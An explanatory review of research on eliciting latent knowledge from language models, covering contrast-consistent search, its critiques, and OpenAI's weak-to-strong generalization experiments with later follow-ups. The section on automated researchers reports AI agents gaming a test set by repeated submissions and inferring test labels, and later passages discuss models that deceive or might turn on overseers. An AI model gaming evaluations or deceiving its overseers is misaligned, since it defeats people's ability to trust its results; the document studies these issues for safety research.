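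This result occurs because the model represents combinations of the added word and the label before it, as well as the word itself. A probe that followed only the word would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and "ends in Banana" doesn't flip between them. The example below uses made-up numbers for one activation to show how the combinations could work.

| End of the text | Activation | Average for that label | After subtraction |
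|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The activation flips within each pair, as truth does. CCS's normalization leaves the activation unchanged because the averages for both labels are already zero. A probe that reads it will classify every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative. Varma wasn't sure what the model was computing, but thought that almost any computation involving both words could produce an activation like this.

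The effect did not appear in every test. On DBpedia, a dataset for sorting texts by topic, the simpler methods still found the right topic with Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected. Real datasets would not have "Banana" added to half their examples, but they may contain other patterns that researchers haven't noticed.

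### Alice's opinion

In a more realistic version, the researchers replaced the random words with somebody's opinion. The text described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The researchers chose her verdict on each review at random and added it after the review. The unlabeled methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and T5, while it took about five on the instruction-tuned T5.

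The probe seems to have found the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues mention another explanation in a footnote. The probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's verdict matches the word at the end of the text. In that case, the experiment is similar to the banana one, and the model need not represent Alice's beliefs.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. Chinchilla's prompt included a few examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She answered correctly, except that she refused to say when a text was about a company because she disliked capitalism. The probe then classified a new text. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Burns and colleagues picked the run with the lowest loss, but that gives no principled way to choose between the correct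 answer and Alice's, because both are consistent.

This experiment comes closest to testing for the human simulator, but its evidence is the weakest. The simpler methods stayed accurate on companies, as did CCS on the instruction-tuned T5. On the original T5, the probes seemed mostly to separate companies from everything else. Laurito and colleagues later couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models. So CCS can recover a character's unstated answer, but there is little sign that it usually does.

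Farquhar and colleagues also tried changing only the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid myths raised accuracy, especially for the simpler methods. They argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on such wording. This test is less decisive than the others because instructions can change what a model works out as well as what a probe finds. Even so, researchers would need labels to choose between the prompts.

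### Repairing the normalization

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called Cluster-Norm, which averages the two activations in each pair, groups the pairs by these averages, and normalizes each group separately. In the example above, averaging cancels the 1 and −1 in each pair but keeps the effect of the word "Banana", because both texts contain it. The pairs therefore split into a Banana group and a Shed group. Within the Banana group, every text labeled "positive" has an activation of 1, so subtracting their average leaves zero and removes the distracting feature. The difference between true and false labels remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

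On Mistral-7B, a smaller and more recent model, this raised CCS accuracy from 53 to 77 per cent for film reviews with random words added. The simpler method improved from 51 to 81 per cent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 per cent.

Cluster-Norm handles the banana problem well, but it doesn't solve the human simulator problem because, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't separate knowledge from simulated knowledge. Negating a statement flips what a human would say about it, just as it flips the statement's truth, so both cancel out in the pair's average and remain after normalization.

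Schouten and Bloem (2025) made a different improvement, rewriting CCS as a problem with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy. The exact solution makes the search cleaner, but the objection is mainly to the search criterion.

### Would more constraints help?

Researchers could require a probe to follow more logical rules than the one about negation. For example, it should call "A and B" true only when it calls both A and B true. This would probably exclude features like the banana one. But any assignment of truth values to unrelated simple statements can be extended consistently to every combination of them, so logic alone can't determine which simple statements are true, and a person with coherent but mistaken beliefs would pass every such test.

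Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have this problem, because powerful models will represent the beliefs of many people and other agents. Varma gives the example of a false statement that Republicans would endorse. A model reading text that seems to come from a Republican might represent both that the statement is false and that Republicans would endorse it, and both features would satisfy the consistency rule.

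Burns's essay had already warned that CCS might find what a human would say, so the DeepMind results weaken the essay less than they weaken the CCS paper's suggestion that few other features share truth's structure. Burns had also acknowledged that a model might track a particular person's view if the prompt mentioned that person, as the Alice prompts did.

The remaining disagreement is about how many such features there are. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Burns thought a model would represent few of them consistently. Neither side had counted them. The banana result also complicates Burns's plan to list them all and choose among them, because a search for truth-like features may return some that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

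It is still unclear whether some further constraint could single out knowledge. In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no technique they tested, old or new, performed reliably well on three realistic challenges. Roger was a co-author.

### Did the criticism prompt the change of approach?

OpenAI's paper on weak supervisors and the DeepMind paper appeared within days of each other in December 2023, so the publication of one can't have prompted the other. But Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns for discussions and comments on drafts, so he knew something of their work before it came out. By then OpenAI's experiments were probably well under way.

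Roger published his criticisms on 13 March 2023 and thanked Burns for answering many questions about CCS, so Burns knew about this line of criticism some nine months before the OpenAI paper. The criticisms from the spring could therefore have had an influence, but this doesn't show that they did.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the field's choice at the time as one between two problems, and they thought it unclear which was harder. Methods without labels need a way to distinguish knowledge from other features, while methods with labels need accurate answers to questions that people can't answer. OpenAI's experiments studied a version of the second problem, in which labels are available but often wrong.

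## OpenAI's 2023 experiments with weak supervisors

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Burns was the only author of the CCS paper on the team. Its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), came out that December. The researchers wanted to know how well a capable model would do if it learned from the labels of a much less capable one.

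Burns and colleagues imagine a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code was safe, or even whether it did what the user asked. They couldn't study that case directly because no such model existed, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

### How the experiment works

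The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and finetune a small pretrained model on the correct labels for one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half. Its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
3. The researchers finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.
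5. They test all three models on new questions whose answers they know.

If the student scores higher than the supervisor, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. In most of the language tasks, the weak labels are probabilities, so a statement that the supervisor rates as 30% likely to be true gets a label of 0.3.

The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

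Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, mistakes included, but it could still outperform its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably also has some grasp of whether that code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only need to indicate which of its abilities to use, and labels that are often wrong may be enough for that.

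The researchers needed correct labels to train the supervisor and to score the results. They also checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, which could have led them to pick methods that happened to suit their test questions. To guard against this, they held back the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks during development.

### Performance gap recovered

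The paper's main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100 per cent.

A small experiment with images shows how this works. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The students were newer models trained with DINO, a method for learning from images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their activations.

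| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |

The larger student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42 per cent. The smaller student has a higher PGR, even though it classified fewer images correctly, because the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling was smaller. PGR is therefore a poor guide to which student to use. It is also unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor and ceiling are two points apart, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 50 percentage points.

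Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as everything the strong model knows about the task. This is only roughly right, because training on correct labels can also teach a model something new, and other kinds of training might bring out more of what it knows than finetuning does.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The researchers first tried naive finetuning, in which the student trains on the weak supervisor's labels. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

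| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

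The language benchmarks covered ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. The researchers turned each benchmark into yes-no questions. For example, a science question with four possible answers became several items that each paired the question with one answer and asked whether that answer was correct.

For chess, the researchers used puzzles from the website Lichess and asked the models for the best first move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. The models had seen many games by fairly strong players in pretraining, so the large ones could solve some puzzles without finetuning. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles after finetuning than before. A student can therefore beat its supervisor and still have lost ability by learning from it. PGR doesn't measure this loss because it leaves out the student's performance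 before finetuning.

The third task is the closest to how developers train chat assistants. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the assistant. Weak supervision did worst on this task, which Burns and colleagues took as evidence that today's training from human ratings may work poorly on superhuman models. The task is also an odd test of whether a model can report what it knows, because the "correct" labels are human preferences, so even a perfect score would only show that the student predicts human raters well.

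### How much did the students need to be taught?

The strong results on language tasks could mean that training on weak labels works surprisingly well, or that the largest models needed little training. To find out, the researchers tested models on seven of the tasks without finetuning, putting five correctly labeled examples in the prompt and asking a new question. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest did about as well on many tasks as after finetuning on correct labels. The researchers concluded that a simple prompt can bring out much of these models' knowledge of the tasks.

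The language results are weaker evidence about superhuman models because the pretraining text probably contained questions much like the ones in the benchmarks, along with people's answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in text, and could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage and acknowledge that it may make their results too optimistic.

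The image experiment was meant to test whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express. DINO models have never seen a label such as "dog" or "teapot" and can't be prompted for one, yet as students, they recovered about half of the performance gap. So weak labels can bring out such knowledge. But the images show things that people can easily name, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

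### Letting the student disagree

Naive finetuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the weak labels, including when it is right and the supervisor is wrong. The confidence loss reduces this penalty by replacing each weak label with a mixture of the label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is the student's probability rounded to 1 ("true") or 0 ("false"). The weight a determines how much the student's own answer counts. Training uses cross-entropy, a standard loss that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target.

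Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a label of 0.3 but the student leans towards "true". With a = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target pushes the student towards "true", whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pushed it towards "false".

In the experiments a starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the same weak label of 0.3, the target changes as follows:

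| a | Target if the student leans "true" | Target if the student leans "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

At the start, the target depends only on the supervisor's label. Once a reaches 0.75, the target for a statement that the student classifies as true can't fall below 0.75, even if the supervisor gives it a probability of 0. The supervisor therefore probably has most of its influence early on, when the student is still learning what the task is. If the student has settled on a wrong answer by then, it may become more confident in it.

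The researchers set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of the student's predictions in each batch round to true, rather than fixing it at 0.5. This prevents the student from drifting towards giving the same answer to everything. The method relies on knowing roughly how many statements are true, and is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. It made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few.

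With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point of about half the gap for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the improvement would still be large. With the confidence loss, the student recovered almost the whole gap on many datasets. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the resulting model typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

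The method worked best when the student was far more capable than the supervisor. With smaller students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning, perhaps because their own answers were less worth keeping. It also failed on the task closest to real practice, which used the preference data for ChatGPT.

### Taking several small steps

In chess, students learned well from supervisors only slightly weaker than themselves but poorly from much weaker ones. This suggested bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one. Alignment researchers had long discussed a similar plan for superhuman AI, in which people would align a slightly superhuman system and use it to help align a more capable one.

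A hypothetical example shows why intermediate models can help. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles and the largest model could solve 50 per cent if it had correct labels. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor and recovers 5 per cent of the gap, it reaches 21.5 per cent. Now suppose there are two models in between, with ceilings of 30 and 40 per cent when given correct labels, and each model supervises the next. If each student recovers 40 per cent of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling, the first reaches 24 per cent, the second about 30 and the largest about 38.

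Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models in this way, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

In early trials, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. This makes sense. A wide gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR in either setting, so splitting the gap into smaller steps couldn't help much.

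### Making the task easier to find

For reward modeling, the researchers tried to make the concept of a good response more salient in the model's representations. Earlier work had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive. Similarly, a model trained on many conversations with an assistant might learn to represent what makes a response good.

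The researchers therefore gave the student an extra round of next-word prediction on the conversations and responses in the preference data, without showing it which responses people had preferred. The student then trained on weak labels as before. The extra round, called generative finetuning, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improves models trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training to keep the comparison fair.

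Most of the gap still remained. PGR reached 30 to 40 per cent only when the researchers also stopped training when the student did best on the correct labels, which is impossible without those labels. The student may also have learned what a good response looks like from the text itself, because people or stronger models had written some of the responses, although the data included badly rated responses as well as good ones.

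Another experiment tested salience more directly. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe on the large model's final activations, and it reached 72 per cent accuracy on average. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent when they first finetuned the model on weak labels, and to 82 per cent when they first finetuned it on correct ones. Finetuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe trained after weak finetuning was also noticeably more accurate than a student trained naively on the same weak labels, so a weakly supervised model can still hold better information than its answers reveal. But training the probe required correct labels, so this isn't yet a way to elicit that information.

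Most of the other methods the team tried were disappointing. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 per cent. Rewarding the student for giving the same answer to rephrased questions brought no improvement on the datasets tested. However, the researchers hadn't tuned these methods carefully, and later work had more success with selecting labels.

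### Repeating the experiment with open models

OpenAI released code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. But outsiders could not inspect the models behind the paper's main results, and the reward modeling results also relied on private data. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B (about half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (about eight billion) as the student.

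PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. On another four, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores. The positive results are good evidence that the basic effect isn't specific to the GPT-4 family, at least for language tasks.

The evidence for the confidence loss was less clear. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, because EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph and found that the confidence loss made little difference there either. The rise to nearly 80 per cent occurred with a much wider gap between supervisor and student, which the replication didn't test.

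EleutherAI also tried having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and using probes on the student's activations to remove or replace suspicious labels. None of this consistently helped. The team suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is possible, but the failure of a few methods doesn't rule out a better one where the student remained below the ceiling.

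### Better labels through debate

Researchers can also try to improve the supervisor's labels before the student is trained on them. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had copies of a strong model argue about a question and gave the arguments to the weak model as context during its training. They used several weak models because a single one made poor use of long arguments. They report that combining debate with several weak models improved results on OpenAI's language benchmarks.

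For this to work, a weak model has to get reliable information from a strong model that it can't fully trust. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a weak model can do this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a version without the critic.

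The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. It helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. It had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them.

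Elasky and colleagues also found that one round of criticism gave most of the benefit, which reduces the computation the method needs. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also didn't train a student on the improved labels, so we don't know how much of the gain would carry over to it. In their tasks, the judge can check an objection against the problem, which may not be possible for the claims that ELK is about.

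### Choosing which labels to trust

OpenAI's attempt to keep only the supervisor's most confident labels had mostly failed, perhaps because a supervisor can be confident and wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label is correct. They train the network on one dataset with correct labels and use it to select the supervisor's labels on a different dataset that lacks correct labels. For general knowledge questions, they trained it on one large benchmark and used it to choose training examples for five others.

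In five of eight pairings of supervisor and student on these questions, students trained on the selected labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones, with no statistically significant difference, and in one pairing they did better. In mathematics, where the selection network was trained on easier problems, students achieved roughly 90 per cent of the improvement that correct labels would have given.

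But Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. Their results for a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion show how much the choice of baseline matters. The PGR column below applies OpenAI's formula to their figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of improvement over the untrained student | PGR |
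|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | – | 0% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% | 78% |
| Student trained on unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% | 87% | 97% |
| Student trained on selected labels | 87.1% | 101% | 100% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

On OpenAI's measure, the large model has a PGR of 78 per cent before it learns anything from the supervisor. The measure used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues better shows what the weak labels contribute for strong modern models on familiar tasks. Even on that measure, unfiltered labels gave 87 per cent of the possible improvement in this case.

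About 98 per cent of the labels that the selection network kept for the knowledge questions were correct. With so few errors left, the student's success there doesn't show that it can overcome errors in its supervisor's labels. The difficulty now lies in training the selection network, which needs trusted labels on similar questions. The network worked across datasets with the same format but did worse when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. EleutherAI's unsuccessful filters were trained only on weak labels, so the trusted labels may explain why this network succeeded.

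Filtering can also leave too many easy questions, since those are the ones a weak supervisor gets right. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that this can hurt a student's performance on hard questions. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100 per cent for some models on two mathematics benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, however, say their method works partly because it tends to keep easier examples. Both can be right if easy examples are a good place to start but not enough on their own.

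### Automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported the largest improvement so far in predicting which chat responses people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI had done worst. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion.

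Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, starts with a CCS probe on the student's activations. It treats one of the probe's two groups as true, choosing the option that agrees more often with the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agree.

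The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents had no direct access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a tuning set. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. In mathematics, an agent ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

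Results on other tasks are better evidence, because the agents developed their methods only on the chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code.

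The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's preference between the two responses. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 in the original experiment. On Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The strong model's preferences on this data were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that letting the model reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences.

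## What the move from no labels to weak labels kept and gave up

The work by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI can be read as a continuation of CCS, though they do not call it one. This reading is based on who did the work and how closely its aims and assumptions match those of the CCS paper and the essay Burns published alongside it.

### How the question reached OpenAI

In his 2022 essay, Burns asked how researchers could test whether a method "generalizes beyond settings that we can supervise". He thought there were a few reasonable strategies and pursued one of them, working without labels. He also wrote that research on recovering superhuman knowledge lacked good evaluation setups, and that he had been thinking about the problem. The OpenAI experiments are such a setup. The essay is probably the best documentary evidence of continuity, because it shows that Burns was already working on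 the 2023 question when he published the 2022 method.

According to a review posted under the essay, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the CCS paper. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, with a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that a new group was studying generalization and that Burns was "spearheading" it.

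Leike originally did not want to rely on generalization, because neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of problems and nobody understands why they generalize as they do. He planned for people to check a random sample of an AI's work, so that the unchecked work would be of the same kind as the checked work. The new group asked what would become possible if researchers did understand why neural networks generalize as they do.

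In July, Leike described experiments that split datasets into easy problems, defined as those a small model gets right, and harder ones, then tried to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset. This is easy-to-hard generalization, in which the labels are correct but cover only the easy questions. By December, the main published experiments used a weak model's labels, mistakes included, for questions of every difficulty, and easy-to-hard generalization had moved to an appendix. Burns's move from no labels to weak labels therefore included an intermediate stage, in which the group used correct labels for part of the data.

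Leike (2023) wrote about the finished work in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on his own site. He said he probably wouldn't have come up with the approach himself, but that once Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing. The idea therefore came from Burns, the first author of the CCS paper.

The acknowledgments in the OpenAI paper also support this. The team thanks Christiano, whose 2021 report posed the ELK problem, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the CCS paper, for technical discussions. Burns also thanks both men and Dan Hendrycks for "many formative discussions over the years". Fabien Roger, who had published criticisms of CCS that spring, commented on a draft. The acknowledgments show that these researchers were in contact, but they don't establish which ideas led to which.

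OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He and Burns were among the researchers who wrote a 2025 paper that went back to training without labels, so the two lines of work have shared researchers throughout.

### Why train the model instead of reading it?

Burns doesn't explain in the OpenAI paper why he turned from probes to finetuning. Leike gave his own reason when Filan asked how generalization research relates to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

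Leike said that generalization, unlike training on human ratings, might offer a way to extract the model's "true best beliefs", but that his team hadn't shown this yet. He thought looking for beliefs in the model's internals instead might be fundamentally harder, because researchers who found something that looked like a belief wouldn't know whether it was the best the model could produce or the belief of "somebody smart the model is modeling".

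He didn't name CCS in this answer, but he described the same difficulty that Burns had raised in 2022 and that critics of CCS pressed in 2023. It is less clear that training on labels avoids it. Labels help rule out some of the people a model might be imitating, since a student that answers like a flat-earther will often disagree with the labels. But if the labels come from a person, the student can fit them best by imitating that person.

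Leike also thought interpretability was the more natural tool for finding signs of deception or a secret plan inside a model. Researchers who replace probes with finetuning may therefore lose a way to detect when a model is lying.

### What the two projects have in common

Burns complained in 2022 that much theoretical work on alignment was "either ungrounded or intractable", and that much empirical work wouldn't carry over to superhuman systems. The OpenAI paper opens with nearly the same complaint, that earlier researchers had either addressed the central problem with theory and toy examples or studied people supervising today's models, where the problem doesn't yet arise.

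Both projects try to run experiments on current models that will still be informative about future ones. In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues call an experiment "analogous" to the future problem if its results don't rely on assumptions that will break down for future models. CCS was supposed to meet this standard by never using human judgment. The weak-to-strong experiment tries to meet it by reproducing the limits of human judgment on a small scale and measuring how much damage they do.

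The stated aim also stayed the same. The CCS paper sets out to find knowledge that a model already has, and the OpenAI team wants the weak supervisor to draw out abilities that the student already has rather than teach it new ones. Burns still distrusted answers obtained by prompting, and the OpenAI appendix gives much the same objection as in 2022 as a reason to prefer finetuning. According to the appendix, finetuning encourages a model to output what it knows, however it came to know it. That is right if the labels are correct, but if they contain mistakes, finetuning also rewards the model for learning any pattern in those mistakes.

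#### Salience

Both projects assume that the concept researchers want is salient to the model. In the 2022 project, that concept was truth. The OpenAI team assumes more broadly that a future superhuman model will have a concept, such as honesty, that is natural enough to elicit and that extends to hard cases in a way people would endorse if they understood those cases.

CCS leaves the model unchanged, so in 2022 researchers had to accept whatever salience they found. The OpenAI team tried to increase salience with further training. The team still lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions, so the two projects may be relying on slightly different things.

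#### Deception

Burns's essay assumes that GPT-n, his imagined superhuman model, doesn't try to obscure its representations. The OpenAI team assumes that a model fresh from pretraining will be very intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and so will have no reason to deceive anyone. The two assumptions lead to a similar conclusion, but Burns's would allow for a model that lies in its answers as long as its activations remain readable, while the later one rules out a motive to deceive.

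In the CCS paper, Burns and colleagues suggested that methods without labels might still work on models that had learned to lie to the people rating them, because such methods don't depend on those people's judgments. They hadn't tested this, but it was a possible advantage over any method that uses human labels.

Leike says that people who apply the weak-to-strong approach to questions they can't check are taking a "leap of faith", and that he is not a fan of doing so. A superhuman model should be able to tell when people are relying on it in this way, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He would rather use the method to check models trained in other ways, or combine it with other kinds of checks. Burns and colleagues don't claim that their assumption holds. They list it so that others can test it or find ways to do without it.

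#### Signs of a right answer

If nobody has correct labels, researchers need some other way to recognize the behaviour they want. The OpenAI paper proposes three signs:

- The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong.
- The behaviour should be natural to the student, so that drawing it out doesn't require changing the model very much.
- The student's answers should be consistent, whether in simple logic or under something like cross-examination.

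Burns and colleagues then call for more "unsupervised properties" that could specify the right behaviour. Burns had used the same phrase in 2022 for clues he hoped would separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. This is the closest match between the two texts, and it suggests that he saw labels as adding to the search for such clues, not replacing it.

Some clues worked better than others in practice. CCS was built on consistency, but the OpenAI team tested consistency only by rephrasing questions, which didn't help. Leike's post lists logical consistency as a possible check, along with interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization itself. He argues that a model that passes enough of these checks must be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and he hopes to add checks until no existing model can lie that well.

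Rewarding confidence had more success. The OpenAI team tried a loss similar to the confidence term in CCS, −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest when the probability p is 0 or 1. It helped in early experiments with probes but did less well in finetuning than the confidence loss the team adopted. Burns and colleagues relate the adopted loss to a 2004 technique for learning from partly labeled data and don't mention CCS in this connection.

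CCS and the confidence loss also rely on a rough estimate of what proportion of the statements are true. Weak labels have an advantage here because researchers with unbalanced data could estimate that proportion from the supervisor's answers.

### What the labels cost

In his essay, Burns valued CCS because it looks for truth-like features without any bias towards "what a human would say". Training a model on human labels introduces that bias, because when people get a question wrong, the label matches the feature for human opinion rather than the feature for the model's belief. CCS might still find the human feature, as Burns admitted, but its loss doesn't favor that feature.

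Weak labels also made the method depend on whether a question is too hard for people. Supervisors tend to be right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones, so the labels are least accurate on the questions where researchers most need help.

The easy-to-hard experiments in the appendix give some idea of how much difficulty matters on its own, because all their labels are correct. For chess, the team used puzzles from Lichess, which rates them by how well people do on them. They finetuned models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

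On language tasks, the team rated a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Accuracy generally rose as the training data included harder questions, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well. So accurate labels are not always enough if they cover only problems the supervisor can solve. The chess result should worry anyone who hopes to train a model on problems people can solve and have it solve ones they can't. But that result comes from a single task, and a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

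#### From beliefs to capabilities

The essay is about what a model believes, while the OpenAI paper is about how well a model can perform a task. Honesty becomes one of four abilities the team would like to draw out of a superhuman model. The others are judging whether an AI's behaviour is safe, whether it follows the user's instructions, and whether code is secure.

The paper also shifts its definition of honesty, which the section on earlier work defines as reporting what one believes and the list of abilities describes as judging whether a statement is true or false. A model could be good at judging statements and still not report its own view on anything else.

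The change is smaller than it looks. Burns wrote in a footnote to the essay that he had no strong philosophical commitments about what honesty means for a model, and that what ultimately mattered was whether people could safely act as though its answers were true. Both papers also measured success by accuracy, which counts a right answer whether or not it reflects anything one would call a belief.

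### The end of the single direction

CCS works only if some direction in the model's activations separates true statements from false ones. The OpenAI team's linear-probe experiments show that this assumption is only partly right for the models and tasks they tested.

With correct labels, finetuning scored 82 per cent and a linear probe scored 72. Burns and colleagues conclude that most of these tasks don't have a fully linear solution in the activations they probed. Finetuning on weak labels first raised the probe's score to 78 per cent, closing 60 per cent of the gap.

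This is only moderate evidence against relying on a direction. The team probed only the final activations, and on two of the 2022 models CCS had worked better on the middle layers, so another layer might have narrowed the gap. Finetuning on correct labels can also teach a model things it didn't know, in which case no probe could have closed the whole ten-point gap.

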